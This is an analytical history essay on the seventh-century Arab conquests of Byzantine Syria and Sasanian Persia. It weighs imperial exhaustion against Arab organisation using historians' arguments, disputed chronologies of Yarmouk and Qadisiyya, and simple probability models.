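| Persians at Qadisiyya | Up to 120,000 or more | No agreed figure |
| Muslims at Qadisiyya | Under 10,000 to over 30,000 | 6,000–12,000 (Donner) |
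| Persians at Nihawand | 60,000 (pseudo-Sebeos) | No agreed figure |
| Arabs at Nihawand | 40,000 (pseudo-Sebeos) | No agreed figure |

If Hoyland is right that nobody could feed an army much larger than 30,000 to 40,000 men, even pseudo-Sebeos's figures are probably too high. World History Encyclopedia's *Battle of Yarmouk* puts the Arab army at 20,000 to 25,000 after reinforcements arrived from Medina. Warren Treadgold is the main dissenter on the size of the Byzantine army. He thinks the empire could still concentrate very large forces and suggests that it had 80,000 to 100,000 men or more at Yarmouk. But he puts the whole Byzantine army at about 150,000, so Heraclius would have had to send more than half of it to one place while Italy, Africa and the Balkans still needed troops.

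Hoyland's account of the campaign draws mainly on Christian chroniclers. Heraclius went to northern Syria and gave the command to Vahan, an Armenian general, who marched south from Antioch and routed a small Arab force near Homs. Theodore Trithourios, the treasurer, brought another 10,000 men from Edessa, and the combined army camped beside the Yarmouk. In July the Arabs defeated Theodore's contingent. Theodore quarrelled with the Armenians, who renounced Heraclius and proclaimed Vahan emperor. Theodore's men withdrew. The Arabs then attacked from ambush, and the fleeing Byzantines got stuck in the mud of the flood plain or fell down the valley's steep sides.

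World History Encyclopedia describes Theodore's command as nominal and his presence as meant for the soldiers' morale. If he really brought a third or more of the army and then took it away, his command was more than nominal. The story of Vahan's proclamation needs some caution because chroniclers often blame defeats on treason, but Howard-Johnston also accepts that a split between the two generals ruined the campaign.

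Howard-Johnston puts the events in a different order. In his version, the Arabs first beat the emperor's brother at the Yarmouk and advanced to Homs, but two new Byzantine armies drove them back towards Damascus. Those armies then separated because of Vahan's ambitions, and the Arabs destroyed Theodore's in open country between Damascus and Homs, by early 636 at the latest. This chronology is hard to reconcile with the August dates in the Syriac notes. If he is right, though, Syria fell after at least two major defeats, and Heraclius replaced an army between them.

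We can be fairly confident about the commanders at Yarmouk, the rough location, the Byzantine quarrel and the rout, but not about much else. Popular histories describe a six-day battle in which 36 regiments of Muslim infantry held a line about twelve kilometres long, but chroniclers disagree about whether the fighting lasted one day or six. The line is also too long for the smaller modern estimates of the army's size. An army of 20,000 would have had fewer than two men for each metre, with nobody left in reserve.

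The number of Byzantine dead at Yarmouk is unknown. It cannot have been 70,000, because the army had only 20,000 to 40,000 men, and some survivors reached northern Syria and Armenia. But even a smaller loss would have been disastrous, because by Kaegi's estimates Byzantium had few other regular troops to send against the Arabs. Two Latin sources attribute some of the losses to plague, but this may be a confusion with the plague of Emmaus, which came about two years later.

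### Qadisiyya and its date

The most useful sources for Qadisiyya are pseudo-Sebeos and a history of Caucasian Albania, in today's Azerbaijan, because princes from the Caucasus fought in the battle. Rostam had gathered his army, which included Armenians and Albanians, in north-western Iran, behind the Zagros mountains. He crossed the Tigris in the autumn, pushed the Arabs back over the Euphrates and camped near Hira. The Persians did better in the first encounter. A few days later the Arabs received reinforcements, which pseudo-Sebeos describes as a multitude of cavalry and 20,000 infantry, and the Persian army fell into confusion. Rostam and two Armenian princes died. Juansher, the Albanian prince, was badly wounded but escaped by swimming the Euphrates.

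The Arabic tradition describes several days of single combats, elephants and, at the end, a wind that blew dust into the Persians' faces. It names Sa'd ibn Abi Waqqas, an early companion of Muhammad, as the Muslim commander. Like pseudo-Sebeos, it describes Arab reinforcements arriving after the fighting had begun, although they come from Syria in the Arabic tradition and from Arabia in his account. Rostam had to fight these fresh troops after beating the first army, and since two such different traditions agree on their arrival, they probably did matter.

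Historians disagree about when this happened.

| Event | Common chronology | Howard-Johnston |
|---|---|---|
| Battle of the Bridge | Late 634 | 637 |
| End of the main battle for Syria | August 636 | Early 636 at the latest |
| First siege of Ctesiphon | Not included | Begun in 636, abandoned in 637 |
| Qadisiyya | November 636 | 6 January 638 |
| Fall of Ctesiphon | Early 637 | After a second siege, of eighteen months |

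The Arabic historians disagreed about the date. Al-Tabari preferred year 14 of the Muslim calendar (635–636), but he also reports that other writers chose year 15 or 16. January 638 falls just inside year 16, so Howard-Johnston's date fits both one of the Arabic dates and the Caucasian evidence. His sequence also relies on writers who lived much closer to the events than al-Tabari did. It is probably the better of the two, though few of the dates are secure.

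The choice of chronology affects how strong Persia looks. In the common version, the Bridge was a victory over a raiding force, which the Persians wasted by doing nothing for two years. Both empires then lost their main armies within about three months of each other. In Howard-Johnston's version, the Bridge was part of a large counter-offensive that relieved the capital and cleared the invaders out of Iraq, which an exhausted state would have found difficult. He concludes that the Persian army's fighting ability was undiminished and that the Arabs beat it in battle without help from any basic weakness in its organisation.

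### Why cities surrendered after a battle

After Yarmouk, Heraclius ordered his officials to avoid open battle and hold their positions until he could raise more troops. This made sense for the empire but not for any particular city, as the siege of Homs shows. The people of Homs held out through the winter of 636–637, hoping the cold would drive the Arabs away or Heraclius would send an army. Some wanted to negotiate while they could still get reasonable terms, but others objected that the emperor was still in power. When it became clear that nobody was coming, they surrendered. Cities that made terms usually kept their property and churches in return for tribute, while a city taken by storm might lose everything.

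In 638 John Kataias, the Byzantine governor of upper Mesopotamia, made the same calculation for his whole province. He did not have enough soldiers to defend it, so he offered the Arabs 100,000 gold coins a year to stay on their side of the Euphrates. Heraclius was furious and replaced him with a general, but did not send an army. The general refused to make the next payment, and the Arabs crossed the river in 639–640. Edessa opened its gates, and Tella, which resisted with a garrison of 300, fell to an assault.

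Caesarea, in Byzantine Palestine, could get supplies by ship, and it held out until May 641, almost five years after Yarmouk. The Arabs needed 72 siege engines to break through its walls. Its unusually large garrison, reportedly 7,000 men, also helped it resist. Cities in inland Syria depended for relief on a field army that no longer existed.

The same thing happened in Egypt. The Arabs won a battle at Heliopolis in 640 and then besieged Babylon, a massive fortress near modern Cairo, without the equipment to break its walls. The garrison surrendered in April 641, after about seven months. By then it knew that Heraclius was dead and that his heirs were fighting over the throne, so help was unlikely soon. Alexandria agreed to surrender terms later that year, although the Arabs had failed to take it by force.

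### The armies that came too late

Both empires did raise more troops. Around early 638, while the Arabs were recovering from their defeats in Iraq, Byzantine forces attacked northern Syria from Cilicia in the west and across the Euphrates in the east. In al-Tabari's version, they and their allies from upper Mesopotamia besieged the Arab commander in Homs. The allies went home when they heard that another Arab army was marching on their own towns, and the attack collapsed. The attack came about eighteen months after Yarmouk, when Homs had already been paying tribute to the Arabs for about a year.

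Heraclius then gave up Syria and used the Taurus mountains, between Syria and Anatolia, as his defensive line. Arabic historians report that he removed people and garrisons from the country between Antioch and Tarsus so that an Arab army would find nothing to live on there. This protected Anatolia, but the remaining cities in Syria could not expect to be rescued.

The Persians kept fighting longer. After Qadisiyya the Arabs occupied lower Iraq and besieged Ctesiphon again. Yazdegerd had Rostam's brother Khurrazad evacuate the court and the treasury towards the mountains, but an Arab force caught the convoy and captured much of the treasure. The Persians tried to make a stand at Jalula, at the foot of the Zagros. In the Arabic accounts they dug in behind a trench and held the position for months. Hoyland suspects that Jalula was just the fight over the convoy. In either case they lost, and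 Yazdegerd fled into Iran.

According to pseudo-Sebeos, the Persians and Arabs fought for three days in about 642 at Nihawand, which commands the main road from Iraq onto the Iranian plateau. Then the Persians heard a rumour that the Arabs had received reinforcements, and they abandoned their camp in the night. The Arabic tradition instead describes a great slaughter in which the Muslim commander also died. Pseudo-Sebeos wrote within about twenty years of the battle and had no obvious reason to leave out a massacre, so his version deserves at least as much weight. If he is right, much of the Persian army survived Nihawand but would not fight another battle.

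The empires did have some reserves. Persia fielded major forces in 637, at Jalula, and again in 642 at Nihawand, and Howard-Johnston counts two Persian field armies still in existence in 652. But he dates Nihawand about four years after Qadisiyya, and the Arabs had been collecting Iraq's taxes for most of that time. The king had to raise each new army from a smaller and poorer territory.

### A simple model of reserves

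Suppose an attacker wins each battle with probability 0.7 and has to give up after one defeat. If the defender has only one army, the attacker takes the province 70% of the time. If the defender has two armies, the attacker has to win twice, and the chance falls to 0.7², or 49%. With four armies, it is 0.7⁴, or about 24%. The attacker fights equally well in all three cases, and only the number of defending armies differs.

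The Arabs could also try again, as they did after the Bridge. Let *p* be the chance of winning a battle, *n* the number of victories the attacker needs, and *k* the number of defeats that would end the invasion. The chance of success is then:

P = pⁿ × [1 + n(1 − p) + n(n + 1)(1 − p)²/2 + …], with *k* terms in the brackets

Each term covers one possible number of defeats along the way, starting with none. With *p* at 0.7, this gives:

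| Victories needed | First defeat ends the invasion | Attacker can survive one defeat | Attacker can survive two defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 91% | 97% |
| 2 | 49% | 78% | 92% |
| 4 | 24% | 53% | 74% |

An attacker with a 70% chance of winning each battle has a 74% chance of winning a war in which it needs four victories and can survive two defeats. This is slightly better than its chance in a war decided by a single battle. Having several armies therefore does not make a defender safe if the attacker can also replace its losses.

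The exhaustion thesis tends to combine two claims that the model separates. War losses could have made Byzantine and Persian soldiers worse at fighting, which would raise *p*. Or the soldiers could have been as good as ever but had fewer troops to replace them, which would lower *n*. Howard-Johnston's evidence of veteran armies and an effective Persian counter-offensive counts against the first claim. It is much weaker evidence against the second, at least for Byzantium, whose spare regulars amounted to little more than one field army.

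The model treats each battle as independent, but winning one made the next easier. Many of Byzantium's Christian Arab allies changed sides after Yarmouk, captured tax revenue fed Arab soldiers, and the Persians who fled from a rumour at Nihawand had already suffered years of defeats. If the attacker's chance of winning rises from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95 over four battles, its chance of winning all four is about 48%, compared with 24% if it stays at 0.7. Momentum can therefore offset much of the defender's advantage from having more armies.

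But success did not always make the next victory easier. In 643 the Arabs invaded Armenia in three divisions of about 3,000 men, and an Armenian commander destroyed one of them almost completely in the mountains. The model also leaves out time, and an army is much less useful if it arrives after the cities have surrendered.

### Rome after Cannae

At Cannae in 216 BC, the Carthaginian general Hannibal surrounded and destroyed the largest army Rome had ever fielded. Polybius puts the Roman dead at about 70,000 and Livy at a little under 50,000. Cannae was Rome's third major defeat in two years. Capua, the second city of Italy, and much of the south defected to Hannibal. Yet Rome refused to negotiate and won the war fifteen years later.

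Rome had an enormous reserve of men. Polybius reports that a few years before the war the Romans and their Italian allies could in theory call on more than 700,000 infantry and 70,000 cavalry. After Cannae, Rome bought and armed 8,000 slaves, and within about five years it had more than twenty legions in service. It avoided pitched battles with Hannibal in Italy, much as Heraclius told his governors to avoid them in Syria. But Roman armies stayed in the field, so loyal towns could expect help and disloyal ones could expect punishment. Rome retook Capua in 211 BC. Hannibal received very few reinforcements from home.

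Byzantium had plenty of people, probably several times the population of Roman Italy. But the Roman Republic could call up farmers who owed military service, while Byzantium relied on professional soldiers whom it had to pay and train. The war with Persia had used up its money, but its dependence on a small professional army was much older, so it would have had trouble replacing a lost field army even if it had never fought Khosrow.

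### Why Byzantium survived

The Persian king's capital and his richest province were both within easy reach of the desert, so one campaign in Iraq could deprive him of his treasury, his officials and the income to pay another army. Byzantium's losses were enormous, but they were at the edge of the empire, and most of its subjects lived elsewhere. After 642 the emperor still drew taxes from Anatolia, North Africa, Sicily and parts of Italy and the Balkans. He collected and spent them in Constantinople, which was far from the fighting and had the sea on three sides.

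Byzantium could also move troops by sea, which helped Caesarea hold out and allowed an expedition to retake Alexandria in 646. The Arabs soon drove it out, but for several years they had no navy that could threaten Constantinople.

The Zagros mountains did not protect Yazdegerd as the Taurus protected the Byzantines, partly because the Arabs could go around them. Besides taking the road through Nihawand, they attacked through the lowlands of Khuzestan and by ship across the Persian Gulf. Another reason is that the lords of Iran could each make a separate peace. Khurrazad helped the Arabs capture Rayy, near modern Tehran, from a family that had taken part in his father's murder, and the Arabs left him in charge of the city.

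Byzantium also had political trouble. Heraclius's death in 641 led to riots, a coup and the accession of his ten-year-old grandson, Constans II. But the factions in Constantinople were fighting to control one government, and whoever won still had Anatolia and the fleet. Yazdegerd, by contrast, had lost his capital and was moving from province to province, asking local lords for men. When he died in 651 or 652, his son Peroz sought help from China and later set up a court in exile there. Persian princes had regained the throne with foreign troops before, but China was too far away to send an army to Iraq.

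The outcome depended on which empire the Arabs chose to finish first, as well as on geography. Howard-Johnston argues that they gave Iran priority after 642, since an enemy in the highlands could always come back down into Iraq. For about ten years, Byzantium therefore faced raids but no full-scale invasion of Anatolia. When the Arabs attacked Constantinople by land and sea in 654, a storm destroyed much of their fleet. Two years later they began a civil war, and Mu'awiya, who governed Syria, paid the Byzantines tribute to keep the peace. Constans used the truce to divide Anatolia among four standing armies, formed partly from the remnants of the troops who had lost Syria.

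## How much of the outcome came from Arab strength?

The Byzantines beat the Muslims at Mu'ta in September 629, when they had barely begun to restore control of the area. In 634, after nearly five more years to restore it, they lost at Dathin and Ajnadayn. The comparison is rough, because Mu'ta was a small battle and Kaegi believes that Heraclius discharged many soldiers soon after it. But Medina had changed far more than Byzantium in those years. It gained control of Mecca in 630 and subdued most of Arabia over the next three or four years. An explanation based only on the empires' weakness leaves out this growth.

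### Direction from Medina

Howard-Johnston made the fullest case for Arab strength in 2010, eleven years before he argued that Byzantium had come through the Persian war in good condition. In his view, generals in the field took orders from the caliph, and the caliphs concentrated on one main target at a time, first the parts of Arabia that resisted Medina, then Palestine and Syria, then Iraq, and finally Iran.

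He is most impressed by an example from the 650s. After Yazdegerd's death, the caliph Uthman (644–656) moved troops from the far side of Iran to the Mediterranean in little more than a year, and in 654 he sent four forces against Byzantium, two by land and two by sea. An alliance of raiding tribes could hardly have done this. The government in Medina also survived changes of leadership. When Abu Bakr died in August 634, in the middle of the war, power passed to Umar without interrupting operations. Persia had gone through most of its nine rulers in the previous six years.

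Howard-Johnston also emphasises how quickly Medina raised new troops after the battle of the Bridge. He thinks the Arab successes could have ended there, like those of Palmyra, a Syrian desert city whose rulers held much of the Roman east in 270–272 before Rome retook it. Instead, reinforcements came from all over Arabia, and within months the Arabs could face the Persian army on roughly equal terms.

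The case for central control is good for the months before Qadisiyya and very good for the 650s, but much weaker for the first invasion. Howard-Johnston himself says there is no clear evidence of how far Medina coordinated the two columns that invaded in early 634. He also thinks Amr ibn al-As attacked Egypt largely on his own initiative, and that the caliph sent reinforcements only when the prospects looked too good to refuse.

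The claim that the caliphs took one target at a time also depends on the disputed chronology. On Howard-Johnston's dates, the Arabs had finished the main fighting in Syria before they invaded Iraq in force. On the common dates, they fought Yarmouk and Qadisiyya within about three months of each other, so they were fighting two large wars at once. That would still have taken a lot of organisation, but it would not show a strategy of taking one target at a time.

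Howard-Johnston's view that the Persian army had not declined is harder to check. We have no records from that army, so we can't infer much from the lack of evidence for poor organisation. In 632 its troops were still divided into three rival forces. Yazdegerd's government had evidently reunited many of them by 637, but we can't tell how well they worked together.

### How Medina controlled the tribes

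Arabia had plenty of experienced fighters long before Muhammad, and they mostly fought each other. In *The Early Islamic Conquests* (1981), Donner argues that the main cause of the conquests was a new state that could tax these people, recruit them and send them where it wanted. He finds no sign that the Arabs had better weapons, and thinks their cavalry was inferior to the empires'.

Townspeople from western Arabia ran the new state: the Quraysh, Mecca's leading tribe; the early Muslims of Medina; and the Thaqif of Ta'if. They sent agents to the tribes. Nomads are hard to tax because they move around, so some agents waited at the wells where nomads had to bring their animals, and took the tax in camels. When Umar needed soldiers, he asked these agents to send men, and the army picked up more recruits on its way to the front.

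At first, the government in Medina refused to enlist tribes that had fought against it in the ridda, the wars of 632–633 in which Abu Bakr forced much of Arabia to accept his authority. It distrusted these tribes and did not think they deserved a share of the plunder. But it soon ran short of loyal men, and Umar began recruiting the former rebels. According to Donner, they made up most of the army that conquered central Iraq.

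Howard-Johnston supposes that the new troops who joined after the Battle of the Bridge were answering a general call to fight for God. Donner also describes hard bargaining by Jarir ibn Abdallah, a leader of the Bajila tribe, who agreed to bring his large following only in return for extra plunder. The Bajila reportedly provided a quarter of the Muslims at Qadisiyya and were rewarded with a quarter of the farmland of lower Iraq. The figure for the land can hardly be literally true, since the government left most of it with the peasants who worked it. Umar later persuaded the Bajila to give up their grant in exchange for regular pay or gifts of money.

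Arming so many former enemies was risky, so Umar would not let any leader of the ridda command even a hundred men. One of them, Talha ibn Khuwaylid, had claimed to be a prophet and led several tribes against Medina. He fought for the Muslims at Qadisiyya, but when he came back late from a scouting mission in Iran, his companions feared that he had gone over to the Persians. Other rebel leaders married into the ruling families. The chief of the Kinda, for example, married Abu Bakr's sister.

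The government in Medina worked through tribal chiefs and gave them reasons to cooperate, instead of trying to abolish tribal loyalties. It did this because a soldier who deserted a mixed unit could disappear into the desert, but his own chief would know his relatives and probably where to find him.

Pay became the most important of those reasons. The soldiers at Kufa, the new garrison town in central Iraq, belonged to pay units based on when they had joined the fighting in Iraq, and the earliest arrivals received the most. Donner notes that paymasters varied the number of men per unit so that each unit received 100,000 dirhams. The top rate was 2,000 dirhams a year, so 100,000 dirhams would have paid fifty such men for a year. A soldier who rebelled would lose his income. He also lived far from his tribe's pastures, which left fewer fighting men in the desert to resist Medina.

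This system helps explain how the Arabs kept their army together after winning, but it cannot explain the first victories. The money came largely from taxes on conquered peasants, so Medina could not have paid stipends on that scale before conquering them. In 634 it had to rely on religious commitment, the prospect of plunder and the cooperation of the chiefs.

Some of the army's later strength also came from the defenders. Persian cavalrymen changed sides early enough to fight alongside the Muslims at Qadisiyya, according to Donner, and received the top rate of pay. Their defection probably reflected both Arab strength and Persian weakness, since Medina had to make an attractive offer and the men had to think Yazdegerd was unlikely to win.

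Donner's best evidence for the new state's control is that the former rebels did not rebel again during the conquests, even though Medina had armed them and gathered them together. This is persuasive, but they were also winning, and soldiers have less reason to revolt while they keep receiving land and money. Later quarrels over those rewards strained the state. When a governor of Kufa called the farmland of Iraq a garden for the Quraysh, the soldiers' leaders were furious, and in 656 a crowd killed the caliph Uthman. Even in the civil war that followed, most tribesmen supported one member of the ruling elite against another rather than trying to break away.

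Religion matters here mainly because it helps explain this obedience. Howard-Johnston and Donner both think that Islam gave men from rival tribes a reason to accept orders from a caliph who was not their kinsman. Donner admits that, without letters or memoirs, nobody can say how many soldiers fought out of faith. Howard-Johnston adds that the victories strengthened the Muslims' belief that God was on their side, and persuaded many Christians of it too.

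Donner accepts most of the usual explanations based on imperial weakness. He thinks problems such as the long war, the Persian succession crisis and the floods in Iraq made the conquests easier. But he cautiously suggests that the Muslims might have had great success even against empires that had not been "reeling from their recent quarrels".

### An attack in 600

Kennedy's *The Great Arab Conquests* (2007) puts much more emphasis on timing, although he also thinks Islam motivated and united the Arabs. According to *The Crescent and the Scimitar*, a review of the book in First Things, he finds it hard to imagine such spectacular success if Muhammad had set out in 600.

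This claim is weaker than saying that an attack in 600 would have failed, and it does not really contradict Donner. Empires not already weakened might have lost Palestine or the edge of Iraq but kept Egypt and Iran. Donner could call that a great success, and Kennedy could still say it was much less than the Arabs actually conquered.

An attack in 600 would have met two empires at peace, with their reserves not yet spent on the war. Khosrow II had a secure throne and living sons, and the Lakhmids still guarded the approach to Iraq. But Byzantium had already broken with its Ghassanid allies, and Maurice was so short of money that his army overthrew him two years later. So Persia would have been much harder to conquer in 600 than in 636, but it is less certain that Byzantium would have been.

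*Before the Crusades*, another review, published in Christianity Today, quotes a conclusion from Kennedy that complicates the argument about timing. He attributes the Muslims' success to the "unstable and impoverished nature" of the whole post-Roman world, the toughness of the Bedouin, and the appeal and openness of Islam. One war does not impoverish a whole region, and if the post-Roman world was already poor and unstable in 600, that part of his explanation would have applied then too. Kennedy's book also covers conquests as far away as Spain, which the war between Byzantium and Persia never reached, so he needs a broader cause than that war.

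The thought experiment also moves the Muslim army back a generation while leaving it otherwise the same. In 600 there was no state at Medina, Muhammad had not begun to preach, and no Arabian ruler could have sent tens of thousands of men abroad. The experiment isolates the effect of the empires' later weakness only by assuming that the Arabs would have been just as strong without the events of the next thirty years.

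### The empires and the people on their frontiers

Hoyland thinks the empires' decline and the Arabs' rise both started much earlier. He argues that Byzantium, Persia and China were all in decline by the second half of the sixth century, and that the Arab conquests were probably a result of this decline, not its cause. As evidence, he points out that the Turks, Avars and Arabs all made gains against these empires at about the same time. He also cites a sharp fall in building inscriptions and economic activity in the olive-growing region of northern Syria.

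But much of his evidence of decline comes from Arabia itself. Very little trade still passed through the ports on the Arabian side of the Persian Gulf. Yemen lost its independence, first to Ethiopia and then to Persia. No inscription from the oases of north-western Arabia has been dated to the sixth century, though people had carved them there for more than a thousand years. If the Arabs' homeland had declined too, a general decline would not obviously have given them an advantage over the empires.

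He argues more convincingly that the empires changed their neighbours. From the third century, Rome and Persia needed more soldiers to fight each other, and both recruited people from beyond their frontiers. Rome had once scattered such recruits among different units under Roman officers. Later it hired whole groups under their own leaders and gave the leaders money and titles. Chiefs competed for these rewards, and the winners absorbed the losers. The Goths had about fifteen chiefs when they first appeared in the west in the fourth century, but only two large kingdoms by the sixth.

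When people in close contact with an existing state build a simpler one of their own, sociologists call it secondary state formation. This process sped up among the Arabs in the sixth century. The Persian king Kavad I made the Lakhmid chief at Hira overlord of all the Arab tribes in Persian lands, and the Byzantine emperor Justinian responded by making the Ghassanid chief a king. These client kingdoms received subsidies, collected tribute from weaker tribes, held court and raised troops. They also paid poets, whose work helped spread a common language and a sense of being Arab.

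Howard-Johnston makes a similar point about language, although he emphasises Arab strength. He thinks the Lakhmid court did more than any other to create a common Arab identity before Islam, and that this made it easier to unite the tribes later. Persia had supported that court for generations. If he and Hoyland are right, the empires helped create a common identity among the people who later conquered them.

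But neither client kingdom led the conquests. Persia had abolished the Lakhmid kingdom, and Howard-Johnston regards the Ghassanids as a large and loyal part of the Byzantine army at Yarmouk. The leadership came from the Hijaz, the region around Mecca and Medina. According to Howard-Johnston, this was the only part of Arabia that Persia did not control at the height of its power. The Quraysh traded with Syria, and Rome had once recruited soldiers from the country north of Medina, but there is little sign that either empire had paid anyone to build a state in the Hijaz.

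Hoyland's explanation therefore accounts better for the soldiers than for the government at Medina. Imperial service could explain why so many Arabs knew how to fight imperial armies and could think of themselves as one people, but not why the Quraysh and their allies could suddenly make those Arabs obey. A reviewer of Hoyland's book complains that it gives only one short paragraph to the size, planning and organisation of the Arab armies, which Donner and Howard-Johnston consider most important.

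Christianity Today's *Foundation and Empire*, which reviews the same book, goes further and argues that an Arab expansion was already likely long before Muhammad was born. This is plausible for some kind of expansion, because frontier Arabs had already built small states and could raid deep into the provinces. But few people could have expected it to start at Medina or to take in all of Persia.

Hoyland emphasises geography to explain why the Arabs succeeded where the Avars and Turks did not. The Avars and Turks faced strong natural and man-made defences, while the desert opened directly onto Syria and Iraq. But the desert had always done so, so geography can explain why these provinces were easier to invade than others, but not why they fell in the 630s. The Turks did break through in 629, then lost their chance because their khagan died and his confederation fell apart. Medina lost its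 founder in 632 and its first caliph in 634 but came out of both successions stronger, which supports Donner.

### Why the causes cannot simply be added

There is usually no single answer to what share of the outcome came from Arab strength and what share from imperial weakness, as an invented example shows.

Suppose that each side has an even chance of winning every battle. A fresh empire can field four armies, one after another, while an exhausted one can field only two. The invaders have to beat them all. A loose alliance of tribes goes home after its first defeat. Invaders with an organised state behind them can recover from one defeat, as the Arabs did after the Battle of the Bridge, but not from a second.

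| Chance of conquest | Loose alliance | Organised state |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh empire | 6.25% | 18.75% |
| Exhausted empire | 25% | 50% |

Exhaustion alone raises the chance of conquest by 18.75 percentage points, and organisation alone raises it by 12.5. Together they raise it by 43.75 points, 12.5 more than the sum of their separate effects. The extra points appear only when both causes are present, so they can't be assigned to either one alone. A historian who starts with exhaustion will give it 18.75 points and credit the other 25 to organisation, while one who starts with organisation will give it 12.5 and credit exhaustion with 31.25. The first will conclude that organisation mattered more and the second that exhaustion did, even if they agree on every fact.

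If Hoyland is right that the rivalry between Rome and Persia both exhausted the empires and trained their neighbours, then removing the rivalry would change both causes, which the table treats as independent. The realistic alternative to what happened would then be a loose alliance attacking a fresh empire, with a 6.25% chance of success.

But the rivalry's two effects came at very different times. The empires had been training and paying Arab soldiers since at least the fourth century, while the worst of the exhaustion came from the war of 602–628. Without that war, the Arabs would still have had most of their military experience. It therefore makes more sense to ask what difference the war made, as Kennedy does, than to ask what would have happened without the whole rivalry.

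We also don't know whether the last war helped create the state at Medina. The war kept both empires busy while Muhammad was building his community, and Khosrow had no troops to spare for a small town in western Arabia. But neither empire had ruled that region before the war, so they might have ignored Muhammad anyway.

### What evidence would help decide

A firm date for the invasion of Iraq would help most in judging how much of the outcome came from Arab strength. If the main attack came in 636 or later, the Arabs faced a Persia that had reunited under one king, which favours Howard-Johnston and Donner. If it came in 628–632, as Pourshariati argues, they attacked during a civil war, and Persian weakness would explain much more. A dated document or inscription placing one of Medina's officials in Iraq before Yazdegerd's accession would be strong evidence for the earlier date.

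Historians could use coins to test whether Persia had recovered. Numismatists have counted the dies used to strike Ardashir III's coins, and they could use the same method to compare mint output in Yazdegerd's first years with a normal year under Khosrow II. If the mints were producing nearly as much silver in 635 as in 600, the king could probably still pay a large army. A steep fall would support Kennedy's view, though a king can also pay soldiers with old coins or give them land.

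Medina's control is harder to test because most of the evidence for it comes from later Arabic historians, who had reason to present Umar as directing everything. Donner acknowledges that later lawyers tampered with the accounts of taxation and land. Orders, receipts or pay lists from the 630s would be far better evidence, especially if they named the caliph or showed officers moving between fronts. If they showed commanders raising their own troops and keeping the proceeds, the early conquests would look much more like separate raids on weak neighbours.

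The conquerors' earlier careers matter for Hoyland's argument. If many of the officers at Yarmouk and Qadisiyya had served Byzantium or Persia, then imperial money and training helped build the army that beat the two empires. Rezakhani has suggested this about the men who first raided Iraq, but without direct evidence. The Arabic sources give the names and tribes of hundreds of participants, and some of those tribes had long served the empires, but we rarely know what a particular man did before he joined the Muslims.

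## Do rapid conquests depend on a window of weakness?

Historians who disagree about the strength of the Arabs mostly agree that both empires had been in trouble shortly before they lost. They agree much less about what difference the trouble made. Someone who says that the conquests depended on a window of weakness could mean any of the following:

- Weakness was necessary. Healthy empires would have beaten the Arabs, however well Medina organised its armies.
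- Weakness made the conquests faster. Healthy empires would have lost the same provinces, but over several generations.
- Weakness made the conquests more likely. It improved the Arabs' odds, but they could also have lost to weak empires or beaten healthy ones.
- The Arabs chose their moment. They attacked because they saw that the empires were in trouble, so the timing was not a coincidence.

These claims need different evidence. One fast conquest of a healthy state would disprove the claim that weakness is necessary, but would hardly affect the claim about odds. Kennedy doubts that an attack in 600 would have been so spectacular, but he could be right even if weakness affected only the speed or the odds. The claim about timing concerns what the attackers knew and wanted. It could be true even if the weakness made no difference to the outcome, because attackers can misjudge their enemies.

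### Why successful conquests are not enough

People who write about rapid conquest usually start with conquests that succeeded and ask what the defeated states had in common. They often find a recent war, an epidemic or a disputed throne. Suppose invaders attack 200 states and conquer 40, 32 of which were weak at the time. This could happen in at least two ways.

| | Weak states attacked | Weak states conquered | Strong states attacked | Strong states conquered |
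|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakness makes no difference | 160 | 32 (20%) | 40 | 8 (20%) |
| Weakness quadruples the risk | 100 | 32 (32%) | 100 | 8 (8%) |

In both rows, four out of five of the conquered states were weak, so we can't tell the rows apart by looking only at the forty conquests. We also have to look at the 160 invasions that failed. Social scientists call the mistake of studying only the conquests "selecting on the dependent variable", which means choosing cases by the outcome one is trying to explain.

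In the top row, four-fifths of the attacks were on weak states. Perhaps most states are weak at any given time, or perhaps invaders look for weak ones. To tell which, we would also need to know how often a state was weak and nobody attacked it.

The claim about speed has a similar problem, because a study of rapid conquests leaves out slow ones. A list of successful conquests also gives little support to the claim that weakness is necessary, because if almost every state has some serious trouble, almost every conquered state will have had some too.

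Hindsight also makes it harder to judge how weak a state was, because historians look for causes after a defeat, and any ancient or medieval government will have had unpaid soldiers or ambitious generals. If Heraclius had won at Yarmouk, historians might now describe the same treasury and army as signs of recovery. It is therefore safer to judge a state's condition from what happened before the attack.

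### Weak empires that survived

In 260 the Persian king Shapur I captured Valerian near Edessa, the first time a foreign enemy had taken a Roman emperor alive. An epidemic had been spreading for about ten years, the silver coins were losing most of their silver, and a general named Postumus set up a separate government in Gaul, Britain and Spain. Rome was arguably in worse condition than Byzantium in 634, when Heraclius was undisputed emperor and had recently won a war.

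Shapur sacked cities in Syria and Anatolia and deported many of their people to Persia, but he did not hold the provinces. Palmyra's rulers did try to hold them. Odaenathus, its ruler, first fought the Persians on Rome's behalf. After his murder, his widow Zenobia sent an army into Egypt in 270, and within about a year her troops also held much of Anatolia. Her conquests were much faster than the Arab conquest of Syria and Egypt, but in 272 the emperor Aurelian marched east, beat her army near Antioch and again near Homs, and captured Palmyra.

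Rome's troubles let an outsider, Zenobia, take provinces quickly but not keep them. Aurelian had a large Danube army that had just driven invaders out of Italy, while Heraclius had few troops left to send after Yarmouk. Zenobia also had fewer resources than the caliphs, and may not have wanted a separate empire at first. Her mints put Aurelian's portrait on coins alongside her son's until shortly before the war.

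Persia's defeat in 484 was at least as serious as Valerian's capture. The Hephthalites killed King Peroz and destroyed his army, and a Syriac chronicler reports that his successor found the treasury empty. Hoyland cites this defeat to explain why Yazdegerd's death need not have ended the empire. The Hephthalites took tribute and territory in the east, and later lent the exiled king Kavad I troops to regain his throne. Perhaps they gained more from a Persian king who paid them than they would have from governing Persia themselves. Byzantium could have attacked from the west, but a general named Illus had just rebelled against its emperor.

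Byzantium was ready to act in the Persian civil war of 589–591. It already had an army on the frontier, and both the usurper Bahram Chobin and the exiled Khosrow II offered territory in return for its support. According to pseudo-Sebeos, the senate in Constantinople advised the emperor Maurice not to help Khosrow. Maurice helped him anyway, then took the promised border districts and withdrew his army. He wanted peace in the east so that he could move soldiers to the Balkans to fight the Avars and Slavs. He never tried to conquer Iraq, so we do not know whether he could have done it.

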